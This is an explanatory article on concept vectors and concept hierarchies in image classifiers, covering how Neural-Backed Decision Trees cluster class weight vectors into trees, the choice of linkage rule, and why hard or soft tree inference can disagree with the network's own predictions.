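# Concept hierarchies and decision trees built from concept vectors in neural networks

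## Concept vectors, clusters and decision trees

A concept hierarchy for a neural network is a tree that sorts the network's classes into groups, those groups into larger groups, and so on up to a single root. Researchers build such trees from the weights of the network's last layer or from the average activations that similar inputs produce. The tree can show how the network separates its classes. It can also classify an input by following one branch at each fork, from the root down to a class. The main example is the Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT), which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) built from the final layer of ordinary image classifiers.

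### From activation to class score

An image classifier passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, the activation, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The final linear layer turns the last activation into scores. It holds a matrix with one row of weights per class, and the row for class $k$, its class vector $w_k$, is as long as the activation $a$. The score is the dot product of the two (multiply entry by entry, then add up), usually with a constant added:

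$$z_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

This raw score is the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

A toy network with two-number activations and no constants has class vectors (2, 1) for cat, (1, 2) for dog and (−2, 0) for truck. An image with activation (1, 0.5) gets logits of 2.5, 2 and −2, which softmax converts to roughly 62% cat, 37% dog and 1% truck.

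A dot product depends on length as well as direction. Doubling the dog vector to (2, 4) gives dog the highest logit, 4, without changing the vector's direction. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by both lengths, giving a number between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction). In the toy network, cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and cat and truck have one of about −0.89. *HCL-FF* (2026), a paper that borrows NBDT's tree-building procedure for a different training method, treats the rows of the weight matrix as class prototypes and scales each to length one before comparing them. Its rationale is that classes whose vectors point in similar directions are easier to confuse, and so belong close together in a tree.

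### Vectors that stand for concepts

The final layer has a vector for "zebra" if zebra is one of its classes, but none for a concept like "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to make one from labelled examples. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records their activations at some layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. To test whether stripes matter when the network classifies zebras, the analyst moves each zebra image's activation slightly in that direction and counts how often the zebra logit rises.

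One weakness of this method, which decision trees share, is that it always produces a result. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each concept vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from the 50% expected of a meaningless direction.

An even simpler concept vector is the centroid of the activations with the concept minus the centroid of those without it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives it by regression, dividing the covariance between activation and label by the variance of the label. If a share $p$ of the examples show the concept, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the centroids and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so dividing leaves that difference.

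Clustering can find concepts without concept labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presented a method called ACE, which takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It feeds every segment through the network and groups the resulting activations with k-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. After discarding outliers, ACE treats each cluster as a concept and ranks the clusters with the kind of test used in the zebra-and-stripes example.

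People found these clusters coherent. When 30 participants had to spot the odd one out among six pictures, they were right 99% of the time on ACE's concepts and 97% on concepts that humans had labelled. Naming the concepts was harder, and on average 56% of participants chose the most common word or a synonym for it. Some concepts were unexpected. For basketball images, the top-ranked concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected included a jersey.

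Schwalbe (2022) reviews more than thirty such methods in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, and calls the search for a predefined concept in a trained network "concept localization" and the unsupervised search "concept mining". Some of the resulting vectors are perpendicular to a boundary, and an activation shows more of the concept the further it lies in the vector's direction. Others are cluster centres, and an activation shows the concept if it lies near enough to the centre. The tree methods often mix these two interpretations by grouping vectors by distance and then scoring inputs by dot product.

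Later work treats both clustering and competing methods as forms of dictionary learning, which approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a list of concept vectors. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders this way, as small networks that learn such a list. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) argues that unsupervised extraction methods differ only in the constraints they impose. K-means imposes a severe constraint by assigning each activation exactly one entry. A tree relaxes this slightly, since an activation can belong to "dog", "mammal" and "animal" at once, but never to two branches of the same fork.

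### Merging upwards and splitting downwards

*A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) defines a hierarchical clustering as a tree in which each node is a cluster and the clusters at any one depth together cover all the points. Agglomerative clustering builds this tree from the bottom up. Every point starts as its own cluster, and the two closest clusters are merged repeatedly until one is left. In the toy network, the distance from cat to dog is about 1.4, from dog to truck 3.6 and from cat to truck 4.1, so cat and dog merge first, with a centroid at (1.5, 1.5), and truck joins them at the root. With $K$ classes, pairwise merging always takes $K-1$ merges.

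Once clusters contain several points, agglomerative clustering needs a rule for measuring the distance between them. *HCL-FF* uses Ward linkage, which merges the pair of clusters that adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Top-down clustering instead splits the full set in two, for instance by k-means with two centres, and then splits each part again. It chooses the broadest division first, using all the points, whereas agglomerative clustering reaches that division last and cannot undo earlier merges.

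Both procedures return a tree for any set of points, even random ones, so getting a tree is not evidence that the points are nested. However, there is some independent reason to expect nesting in image networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) looked for density peaks, places where activations crowd together, in successive layers of a deep image network. In layer 148, some peaks held a single class, such as iPods or piggy banks, while others held several similar classes. By layer 152, there was about one peak per class. The connections among the animal peaks closely resembled a biological family tree, although the clustering did not use a taxonomy as input.

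### Decision trees that test a weighted sum

A decision tree classifies by asking a sequence of questions. In the classic form each node checks one feature against a threshold, such as "is the patient older than 50?". Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, studied trees whose nodes instead test a weighted sum of all the features:

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_dx_d + a_{d+1} > 0$$

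Such trees are called oblique because the boundary at each node can lie at any angle. Setting every weight but one to zero gives the single-feature test. A single-feature tree has to approximate a slanted true boundary with a staircase of many small cuts, while an oblique tree may need only one cut.

Algorithms usually grow either kind of tree from the top down. They score the available tests by how well they separate the training examples, divide the examples using the best test, and repeat on each part. Searching for oblique tests takes far more computation. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, there are $n \cdot d$ distinct single-feature splits but up to $2^d\binom{n}{d}$ oblique ones. For a hundred examples with ten features, that is 1,000 single-feature splits and up to nearly 18 quadrillion oblique ones. Breiman and colleagues proposed a procedure for oblique trees in 1984. Murthy and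 colleagues extended it with random restarts and random jumps, and settled for good splits because finding the best one is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general).

A trained classifier already contains tests of this form. Cat outscores dog when $(w_{cat} - w_{dog}) \cdot a$ plus the difference of the two constants exceeds zero, which is an oblique test on the activation. NBDT exploits this by taking its node weights from the network's class vectors.

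### From extracted trees to NBDT

According to a survey of "neural trees" by Li, Song and colleagues (2022), researchers in the early 1990s used decision trees to lay out the structure of small neural networks, and also extracted trees from trained networks. Craven and Shavlik presented an influential extraction method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* in the mid-1990s. TREPAN generates artificial inputs, uses the network as an oracle to label them, and grows a tree from the results. It first expands the nodes that many inputs reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network. The artificial inputs make up for the shortage of training examples at the lower nodes of the tree.

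Craven and Shavlik reported each tree's accuracy (the share of test examples it classified correctly) and its fidelity (the share on which it agreed with the network).

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

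On the promoter task the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was meant to describe.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, revived the idea for image data. Each inner node of their tree computes a weighted sum of the pixels and turns it into a probability of taking the right branch, and each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes. Because every step is smooth, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone. It reached 96.76% when its targets also included the predictions of a neural network that scored 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree mimics the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". The tree takes pixels as input and does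 not use the network's activations.

Two years later, ACE took concepts from inside the network but arranged them only as a ranked list for each class. In 2020, Wan and colleagues introduced NBDT, which keeps all the layers up to the last one, clusters the class vectors into a hierarchy and runs the final layer as an oblique decision tree over it. The procedure is still used, for example in *HCL-FF*, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) has a related design in which every inner node holds a set of human-readable concepts.

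Schwalbe's review places NBDT beside ACE, among the methods that mine concepts by clustering. On this reading the leaves are the concepts that the network outputs, the inner nodes are centres of sub-clusters, and each centre is a concept vector in its own right. The classification is useful because it makes clear what an inner node is: a vector in activation space, to which someone may or may not be able to attach a word. It also hides a difference. ACE averages activations, while NBDT averages rows of weights, and a class's weight row need not coincide with the centre of that class's activations. (Schwalbe's account of the decision rule also contains a slip. It has the input go to the child with the smallest dot product, where NBDT takes the largest.)

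### Accuracy, agreement and the network's own groups

Anyone who presents such a tree may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the tree's predictions match the true labels. The second is that they match the network's predictions, including its mistakes. The third and most ambitious is that the network itself uses the tree's groups, so that a split between animals and vehicles, for example, reflects a distinction that the network's processing depends on.

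Two models can have similar accuracy without making the same predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Wan and colleagues report 76.60% accuracy for an NBDT and 77.23% for the original network. Given only those accuracies, the two could agree on as few as 54% of the images or as many as 99%. Models can also agree simply because both are accurate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, though neither learned anything from the other. To check for this effect when a "student" model is trained to imitate a "teacher", they train another student in the same way on an unrelated teacher. If both students agree with the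 first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general competence.

Accuracy cannot replace a direct measure of fidelity, because the two can even move in opposite directions. When Stanton and colleagues trained a network to copy a teacher network of the same design, adding artificial images to the training set raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only weak correlations between agreement and performance in language tasks, whereas *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between agreement and the benefit of distillation, a correlation that matters most when data are scarce.

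Even high fidelity doesn't show that the network itself uses the tree's groups. Suppose we arrange any classifier's classes in a tree at random, with cat beside truck and dog beside aeroplane, and at each fork send the input to the side containing the network's top-scoring class. This tree agrees with the network on every input, even though its groups are meaningless. NBDT's forks follow a different rule, but the example shows that perfect agreement is possible with any grouping.

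In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) made the same point about explanations in general. They proved that an explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still mislead about which features the model uses, because correlated features can stand in for one another. They then built a bail-decision model that used race and gender, and an explanation that left both out. Legal experts who saw the explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who saw the model itself.

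The difficulty is greater for a tree over classes, because an ordinary final layer computes all its logits in parallel, with no step that compares "animal" with "vehicle". Any evidence that the network uses such a distinction must come from how its activations are arranged, or from how its outputs change when someone alters those activations.

The evidence a tree needs depends on what it is for. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that researchers fit to a finished model from models whose structure is itself the explanation. NBDT can be either. If the tree does the classifying, the path an input takes through it is how the answer was produced, and it hardly matters whether the original network would give the same answer. If the tree is meant to explain the original network, its predictions have to match that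 network's, and its groups have to reflect real groups in the network. Li and colleagues doubt that trees fitted after training can meet this standard, partly because many different models can reach similar accuracy on the same data.

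## Building the tree from class vectors

An induced hierarchy is the tree that results from clustering a trained network's own class vectors. Wan and colleagues introduced it as the first stage of NBDT. It requires no images and no extra training, only the weight matrix of the final layer, and it takes four steps:

1. Take the $K$ rows of the matrix, one per class.
2. Divide each row by its length, so that only its direction counts.
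3. Run agglomerative clustering on the rows until one group contains every class. Each merge adds an inner node to the tree.
4. Give each inner node the average of the class vectors at all the leaves below it.

If $L(i)$ is the set of classes below node $i$, the node's vector is

$$n_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k$$

The merges determine which classes are grouped together. The tree uses the averages to route an input, comparing the input's activation with the vectors of each node's children to choose a branch.

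### Four classes in a plane

Suppose a network has four classes whose vectors have length one and lie in a plane, so that an angle specifies each vector: cat at 10 degrees, dog at 30, truck at 100 and ship at 130. The cosine distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

| | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.060 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Dog | | 0.658 | 1.174 |
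| Truck | | | 0.134 |

Cat and dog are closest, so they merge first. The next step needs a distance between a group and a class, and one common choice is the mean distance over all pairs. By that measure, the cat-dog group is 0.829 from truck and 1.337 from ship. Truck and ship are 0.134 apart, so they merge next. The two groups then join at the root, at a distance of 1.083.

The cat vector is (0.985, 0.174) and the dog vector is (0.866, 0.5). Their average, (0.925, 0.337), points at 20 degrees and has length 0.985. The truck-ship node's vector is (−0.408, 0.875), which points at 115 degrees and has length 0.966. The root's vector is (0.259, 0.606), with length 0.659, but no decision uses it, since every input starts at the root.

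The bare tree omits the merge distances, which are 0.060, 0.134 and 1.083. The jump from 0.134 to 1.083 shows that the classes form two tight pairs that are far apart. If ship moved to 160 degrees, twice as far from truck, the bare tree would look the same.

### Raw or normalised rows

Wan and colleagues describe the last step in two ways. Their text normalises the rows for clustering but averages the raw rows to get the node vectors. Their illustration of the procedure instead normalises the rows first and averages the normalised versions. Their implementation follows the text. It never computes node vectors at all, because a dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products:

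$$n_i \cdot a = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k \cdot a$$

A group's score is therefore the mean of its classes' logits, which the network has already computed from its raw rows. (If the final layer adds constants, averaging the logits averages those too.)

Normalising the rows before averaging them does not change the groups, but it changes the node vectors. If the dog row had length 2 instead of 1, the raw average of cat and dog would point at about 23 degrees instead of 20, and its length would rise from 0.985 to 1.48. A class with a long row pulls its group's vector towards its own direction. Normalising first removes that pull, but group scores are then no longer averages of the network's own logits.

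### Why broad groups have short vectors

Even when every class vector has length one, the group vectors do not. Take $m$ vectors of length one, with the same cosine $r$ between any two of them. The squared length of their sum has $m$ terms equal to 1, from each vector with itself, and $m(m-1)$ terms equal to $r$, from each vector with the others. Averaging divides the sum by $m$, and so its squared length by $m^2$:

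$$\|n\| = \sqrt{\frac{m + m(m-1)r}{m^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}}$$

For cat and dog, $m = 2$ and $r = 0.94$, which gives a length of 0.985 again. The average of ten class vectors with a mutual cosine of 0.9 has length 0.95. The length drops to 0.61 with a cosine of 0.3, and to 0.32 with vectors at right angles. As a group grows, the length approaches $\sqrt{r}$. At the lowest possible mutual cosine, $-1/(m-1)$, the vectors cancel and the average is zero.

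A dot product depends on vector length, so a short node vector produces a score of small magnitude. Suppose a fork has a single class on one side and ten loosely related classes, with a mutual cosine of 0.3, on the other. If an activation is at the same acute angle to both node vectors, the group's score is only 61% of the single class's. If the shared angle is over 90 degrees, both scores are negative, and the group's is higher because it is closer to zero.

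*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) avoids this effect by rescaling every node vector to length one. It also averages a node's immediate children instead of all the leaves below it. When one class merges with a group of ten, that class therefore has a weight of one half in the average before rescaling, instead of the one eleventh it would have under NBDT's rule.

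### Which vectors to cluster

Weight rows are the easiest class vectors to obtain because the network already uses them to score its classes, but some networks don't have them. *HCL-FF* uses Forward-Forward training, in which each layer learns separately, without error signals from later layers. Its networks score a class by averaging the activations in a set of channels reserved for that class. To obtain class vectors, the method freezes a trained network, fits a linear classifier to the activations of its last layer, and clusters the classifier's weight rows. The resulting tree reflects the added classifier as well as the network.

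A tree made from weight rows also depends on how good the network is. Wan and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The tree from a WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy separated all the animals from all the vehicles, whereas the tree from a smaller ResNet10 with 93.64% accuracy put airplane, cat and frog together. They conclude that more accurate models have more "visually-sound" weights, though two networks of different designs are weak evidence for a general rule. The odd tree may also accurately reflect the weaker network, in which case the strange grouping comes from the network and not from a fault in the method.

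The second option is to average the activations of each class. This requires labelled images, but it works at any layer. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) measured the distances between class averages in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found that they correlated strongly with distances in WordNet, a hand-compiled hierarchy of nouns. Before averaging, it compressed the activations to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, so the correlation may differ for the original activations.

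A third source is a vision-language model such as CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into a shared space. *Concept Flow Models* averages the CLIP embeddings of each class's training images and clusters the averages to build a tree. It compared this tree with one built from the weight rows of a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings. On each tree, it trained a classifier whose nodes may use only a limited set of named concepts. Class averages gave higher accuracy on four of five datasets, by 3.16 points on UCF-101, a collection of human actions, and by 0.4 to 1.3 points on the other three. On CUB-200, a collection of bird species, the weight rows did slightly better, with 66.24% against 65.79%. *Concept Flow Models* attributes this to CLIP's general-purpose embeddings, which distinguish similar birds poorly. That fits the comparison, since training the linear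 classifier on bird labels adapts its weight rows to those distinctions, while the averages involve no such training.

The shared space also allows the tree to be built from text alone, by embedding descriptions of the classes. Schwalbe and colleagues tried images, text and a combination of the two with 13 vision-language models. Classifying by walking down the tree was 49% accurate on average with image-based trees and 25% with text-based ones. The text-based trees matched human taxonomies better, but only by about 0.015 on a consistency score from 0 to 1. In one image-based tree over the CIFAR-10 classes, bird merged with deer, possibly because wild birds and deer often appear against similar natural backgrounds, but the tree doesn't show the reason.

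A tree built from CLIP embeddings describes CLIP, so it is suitable for Concept Flow Models, which classify from frozen CLIP embeddings, and for the work of Schwalbe and colleagues, who study the vision-language models themselves. It would be a poor explanation of a separately trained classifier, whose class vectors may be arranged quite differently.

### How to measure the distance between groups

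The choice of linkage rule can change the tree. Gowda, Dhulipala and colleagues (2026), in *Chamfer-Linkage for Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering*, describe the classical options. Single linkage takes the distance between the two closest members, complete linkage the distance between the two farthest, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward linkage uses the increase in squared distance to the cluster centres. *HSTTA* (2026), which builds trees over images to help identify the picture a person was viewing from a recording of brain activity, states Ward's cost for groups $v$ and $w$ with $m_v$ and $m_w$ members and centres $\mu_v$ and $\mu_w$:

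$$\Delta(v,w) = \frac{m_v m_w}{m_v + m_w}\,\|\mu_v - \mu_w\|^2$$

The first factor is 0.5 for two single classes and 5 for two groups of ten. Merging the large groups therefore carries ten times the penalty at the same distance, which tends to keep groups similar in size.

In the four-class example, all these rules produce the same tree. If we add frog at 67 degrees, almost halfway between the two pairs, cat and dog still merge first, followed by truck and ship. Where frog goes next depends on the rule.

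| Linkage | Frog to cat and dog | Frog to truck and ship | Frog joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.201 | 0.161 | Vehicles |
| Complete | 0.455 | 0.546 | Animals |
| Average | 0.328 | 0.354 | Animals |
| Ward | 0.418 | 0.427 | Animals |

Single linkage uses only the distance from frog to its nearest neighbour, truck, and not the distance to ship. The other rules put frog with the animals, but Ward does so by a margin of about 2%, and a small change in the weights could reverse that choice. The finished tree does not show which choices were this close.

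Wan and colleagues do not name a linkage rule in their description of the procedure. HCL-FF uses Ward linkage with cosine distance, and Concept Flow Models also use Ward linkage. Ward's formula requires squared Euclidean distances, but for unit vectors these are exactly twice the cosine distances, so Ward linkage can be used with cosine distance. Schwalbe and colleagues use average linkage, with cosine distance because CLIP's training compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

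Complete linkage is useful when every member of a group must be similar to all the others. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) presents CUTTIE, a method for finding which units of a DNA-reading network carry information about its prediction target. CUTTIE uses complete linkage to build one tree over the units and another over the output classes. Any group low in the unit tree therefore contains only units that correlate strongly with all the others, and statistical tests can often detect such a group when they would miss each unit by itself. CUTTIE defines the distance between two units as one minus the absolute value of their correlation, so units that move in exactly opposite directions count as close, whereas cosine distance puts opposite vectors as far apart as possible.

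No rule is best on every dataset. Gowda and colleagues tested the classical rules on 18 real-world datasets, measuring how well the clusters matched known groups, and each rule fell at least 29% short of the best classical result on at least one dataset. Their own rule adds up the distance from each member of one group to its nearest neighbour in the other. It scored 6% higher on average than the best classical rule and was never more than 8% worse. Those datasets may not resemble a set of class vectors, which has only one point per class, but the results are a reason to build a tree with several rules and see which groups recur.

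*Algorithmically Aligned Neural Agglomerative Tree Construction* (Nerem, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the rule from examples of correct trees, and applies this to evolutionary trees and the layout of clock signals on chips. There is no correct tree to learn from for a trained classifier, and a rule trained on WordNet would learn to reproduce WordNet's groups whether or not they exist in the network.

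Centroid linkage merges the groups whose average vectors are closest together, using averages the tree needs anyway. Gowda and colleagues note that under this rule, unlike the four classical ones, a newly merged group can be closer to a third group than either of its parts was. For example, three vectors of length one at right angles to each other are all 1.41 apart, but after two of them merge, their average is only 1.22 from the third. The second merge then happens at a shorter distance than the first, so merge distance no longer indicates how broad a group is.

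### Two branches or many

Pairwise merging yields a binary tree, in which every inner node has two children. This is a poor fit for the three vectors at right angles. All three classes are equally far apart, but the procedure must merge two of them first, and which two it merges depends only on how the algorithm breaks ties. A single node with three children would represent the classes more accurately.

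NBDT's decision rule works with any number of children per node. In their code documentation, *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, Wan and colleagues use this for debugging by setting the number of branches equal to the number of classes. Every class is then a child of the root, so the tree makes only one decision, and choosing the highest-scoring child should reproduce the network's own answer.

Concept Flow Models start from a binary tree and prune it, removing inner nodes whose merge distance falls below a chosen percentile and attaching their children to the node above. The pruning is meant to avoid spreading a limited supply of named concepts over too many nodes. For the main comparisons, the researchers set the percentile so that four inner nodes remained. The tree for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, starts with 99 inner nodes, so pruning removes 95. Without the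 restriction to named concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.67%, compared with 94.75% for an ordinary linear classifier, so the tree itself barely reduced accuracy.

This kind of pruning removes the tightest groups first. In the four-class example, it would first remove the node that joins cat and dog, leaving the root with three children: cat, dog and the truck-ship group. That makes sense for saving concepts, but it does not solve the problem of ties. Solving that would require comparing each node's merge distance with its parent's and removing the node when the two are nearly equal, whether the distances are large or small.

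HSTTA instead fixes the number of groups at each level in advance. It keeps the stages of Ward clustering with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 groups, plus the level of single images. Each coarse group is a union of finer ones, so these levels again form a tree, in which the number of children varies by node. The levels are easy to compare across datasets, but a fixed number of groups may split a natural group or merge two that are clearly separate.

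### Induced trees compared with other sources

Wan and colleagues compared the induced hierarchy with three alternatives, using the activations or class vectors of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network. The first was the WordNet hierarchy. The other two were trees grown on the network's activations. One was a conventional decision tree that chooses its splits by information gain, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class. The other was an oblique tree built with OC1, a program by Murthy and colleagues. TinyImageNet consists of small versions of ImageNet photographs in 200 classes.

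| Dataset | Original network | Induced | WordNet | Information gain | OC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 94.37% | 93.97% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 74.08% | 64.45% | 38.67% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% | 60.26% | 52.09% | 15.63% |

The source of the tree hardly affects accuracy with ten classes. With 100 or 200 classes, the induced tree outperforms the WordNet tree by three to four points and the trees grown on activations by much more.

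Wan and colleagues attribute the low scores of the last two to overfitting. Such trees fit each split to the training examples that reach it, and few examples reach the lower nodes. An induced hierarchy depends only on the class vectors, which the network learned from the whole training set. The explanation is plausible, but establishing it would take evidence that the trees have high accuracy on the training images and low accuracy on new ones.

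The comparison with the information-gain figures also varies more than the grouping of classes. Elsewhere, the paper presents these figures as the results of an ordinary decision tree run on the network's activations. Such a tree learns its own test at every node, while the induced tree takes its tests from the network's weights. The gap of nearly 13 points on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects both the different groups and the different tests. The WordNet column is a better guide to the value of the groups.

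Wan and colleagues argue that WordNet is misleading because it groups classes by meaning instead of appearance. It puts bird closer to cat than to plane because birds and cats are both animals. But birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky in photographs, so an image classifier may well give them similar vectors. The length formula suggests how grouping by meaning could hurt accuracy. If the class vectors in a WordNet group point in different directions, their average is short and a poor match for any one of them.

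Wan and colleagues retrained their networks to suit the induced tree before testing it, which is how the tree could beat the original network on CIFAR-100. The results show that a network can adapt well to groups based on its own weights, but not how well those groups described the network before it adapted.

Wan and colleagues also tried building the tree during training, rebuilding it every ten epochs (passes through the training data) from epoch 67 to epoch 120. This gave 76.04% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about one percentage point below the tree built from fully trained weights, and 94.88% on CIFAR-10, slightly above it. They recommend using fully trained weights, which the CIFAR-100 result supports.

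*HCL-FF* instead uses its induced hierarchy as a training plan. It first trains a network without a tree, builds the tree from that network, and then trains a new network from scratch. In the new network, the early layers learn to distinguish only the broad groups near the root, and later layers learn progressively finer groups until the last layer predicts the class. As in NBDT, a group's score is the average of its classes' scores. If a branch ends early, the method repeats its last class at every deeper level, so every level covers all the classes. Adding the tree to the otherwise complete method raised accuracy from 63.77% to 70.76% on CIFAR-100, but only from 91.05% to 91.83% on CIFAR-10.

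In *HCL-FF*, the induced tree did not beat WordNet. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports 71.01% accuracy with WordNet, 70.76% with the tree built from classifier weights, and 69.59% with a tree built from Word2Vec vectors, which represent the class names and are learned from text. The first two are too close to rank, given that the full method with the weight-based tree averaged 70.09% over five separate runs. All three trees did far better than no tree, but without a random tree for comparison, it is unclear how much of that gain depended on grouping the classes sensibly.

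On the same dataset, using WordNet lowered NBDT's score by three points but did not lower HCL-FF's, perhaps because the two methods use the tree differently. In NBDT, every prediction passes through the tree's forks, so an input can take the wrong branch when a group contains classes that look nothing alike. HCL-FF uses the groups only as targets for its earlier layers and takes its final answer from the scores of the individual classes.

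## Deciding from the top down, and why the tree can contradict the network

An NBDT gets its answer from the forks of its tree, so whether it agrees with the original network depends on how it scores those forks. If every class is directly below the root, the tree gives the same answer as the network. The two can disagree once the tree has inner nodes below the root, because each of those nodes uses one vector to represent several classes.

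### Hard and soft inference

Hard inference follows a single path. At an inner node $i$ with children $C(i)$, the input goes to the child whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C(i)} \; n_c \cdot a$$

The same step repeats at the chosen child until the input reaches a leaf, and that leaf's class is the answer.

Soft inference scores every fork in the tree. It applies the softmax function to the scores of each set of siblings, which gives the probability of moving from node $i$ to child $c$:

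$$p(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(n_c \cdot a)}{\sum_{c' \in C(i)} \exp(n_{c'} \cdot a)}$$

The probability of a class is the product of these values along the path from the root to its leaf:

$$P(k) = \prod_{(i \to c)\ \text{on the path to}\ k} p(c \mid i)$$

The tree predicts the class whose path has the highest product of probabilities. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language introduction to NBDT, includes the program's output for a picture of a cat. The four steps have probabilities of 99.47%, 99.20%, 99.42% and 99.86%, which multiply to about 98%.

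Multiplying probabilities down a tree of classes is older than NBDT. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) traces it to language models, where Morin and Bengio used a binary tree derived from WordNet to reduce the computation needed for word prediction. Those models train a classifier for each fork, whereas NBDT gets its fork scores from the averaged weight rows. *Concept Flow Models* also scores a class by the probability of reaching its leaf, and named concepts determine the steps.

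*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li et al., 2022) describes the usual trade-off between hard and soft inference. Hard inference needs the least computation and is easier to interpret, because a reader has to understand only the nodes on one path, whereas soft inference involves every node. But hard inference usually loses some accuracy, since later nodes can't correct a wrong decision near the root. Many designers therefore train a tree with soft inference and switch to hard inference afterwards.

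A hard walk down the tree saves little of NBDT's total computation, because the earlier layers of an image network need far more computation than the last one. With stored node vectors, the walk takes about 20 dot products instead of 1,000 for a balanced binary tree of 1,000 classes. The more important difference is readability. Under soft inference, the winning class can lie outside the group that scores highest at the root, and then the path to that class does not by itself explain why it won.

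### What averaging does to a strong logit

A node's score is the mean of the logits of the classes below it, so both kinds of inference can be run from the tree and the $K$ logits, without the image, the activation or the weights. Two images with the same logits therefore always take the same path, and any disagreement between the tree and the network comes from how the tree combines the logits.

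Because a group's score is an average, when one class's logit rises and the others stay the same, the score of a group of $m$ classes rises by only $1/m$ of the change. If the logit rises by 4, the score of a group of two rises by 2, and that of a group of 50 rises by 0.08.

In this example, the tree first separates {A, B} from {C, D} and then splits each pair. The table gives the logits for two inputs, along with the class probabilities from the network's softmax and from soft inference.

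| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input: logits | 5 | −3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Network | 0.942 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Soft inference | 0.377 | 0.000 | 0.342 | 0.280 |
| Second input: logits | 6 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| Network | 0.936 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Soft inference | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.220 |

For the first input, {A, B} has an average of 1 and {C, D} an average of 1.5. Hard inference takes the second branch and ends at C, although the network gives A a probability of 94%. Soft inference assigns only 38% to the {A, B} branch, but nearly all of that goes to A. C and D split the other 62% and have similar logits, so C gets only 34% and soft inference narrowly selects A.

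Soft inference also fails to recover the network's answer for the second input. The averages are 1 and 2.5, so {A, B} receives 18% and {C, D} receives 82%. C is clearly ahead of D within the second pair and ends with about 60%. Hard inference also ends at C. The network assigns A a probability of 94%, but soft inference ranks A third.

B's low logit causes the disagreement in both cases. It is evidence that the image does not show a B, and it has no effect when the network compares the logits of A and C. But A and B share a branch, so averaging their logits makes the evidence against B count against A too. If A were on its own branch, it would win under either rule.

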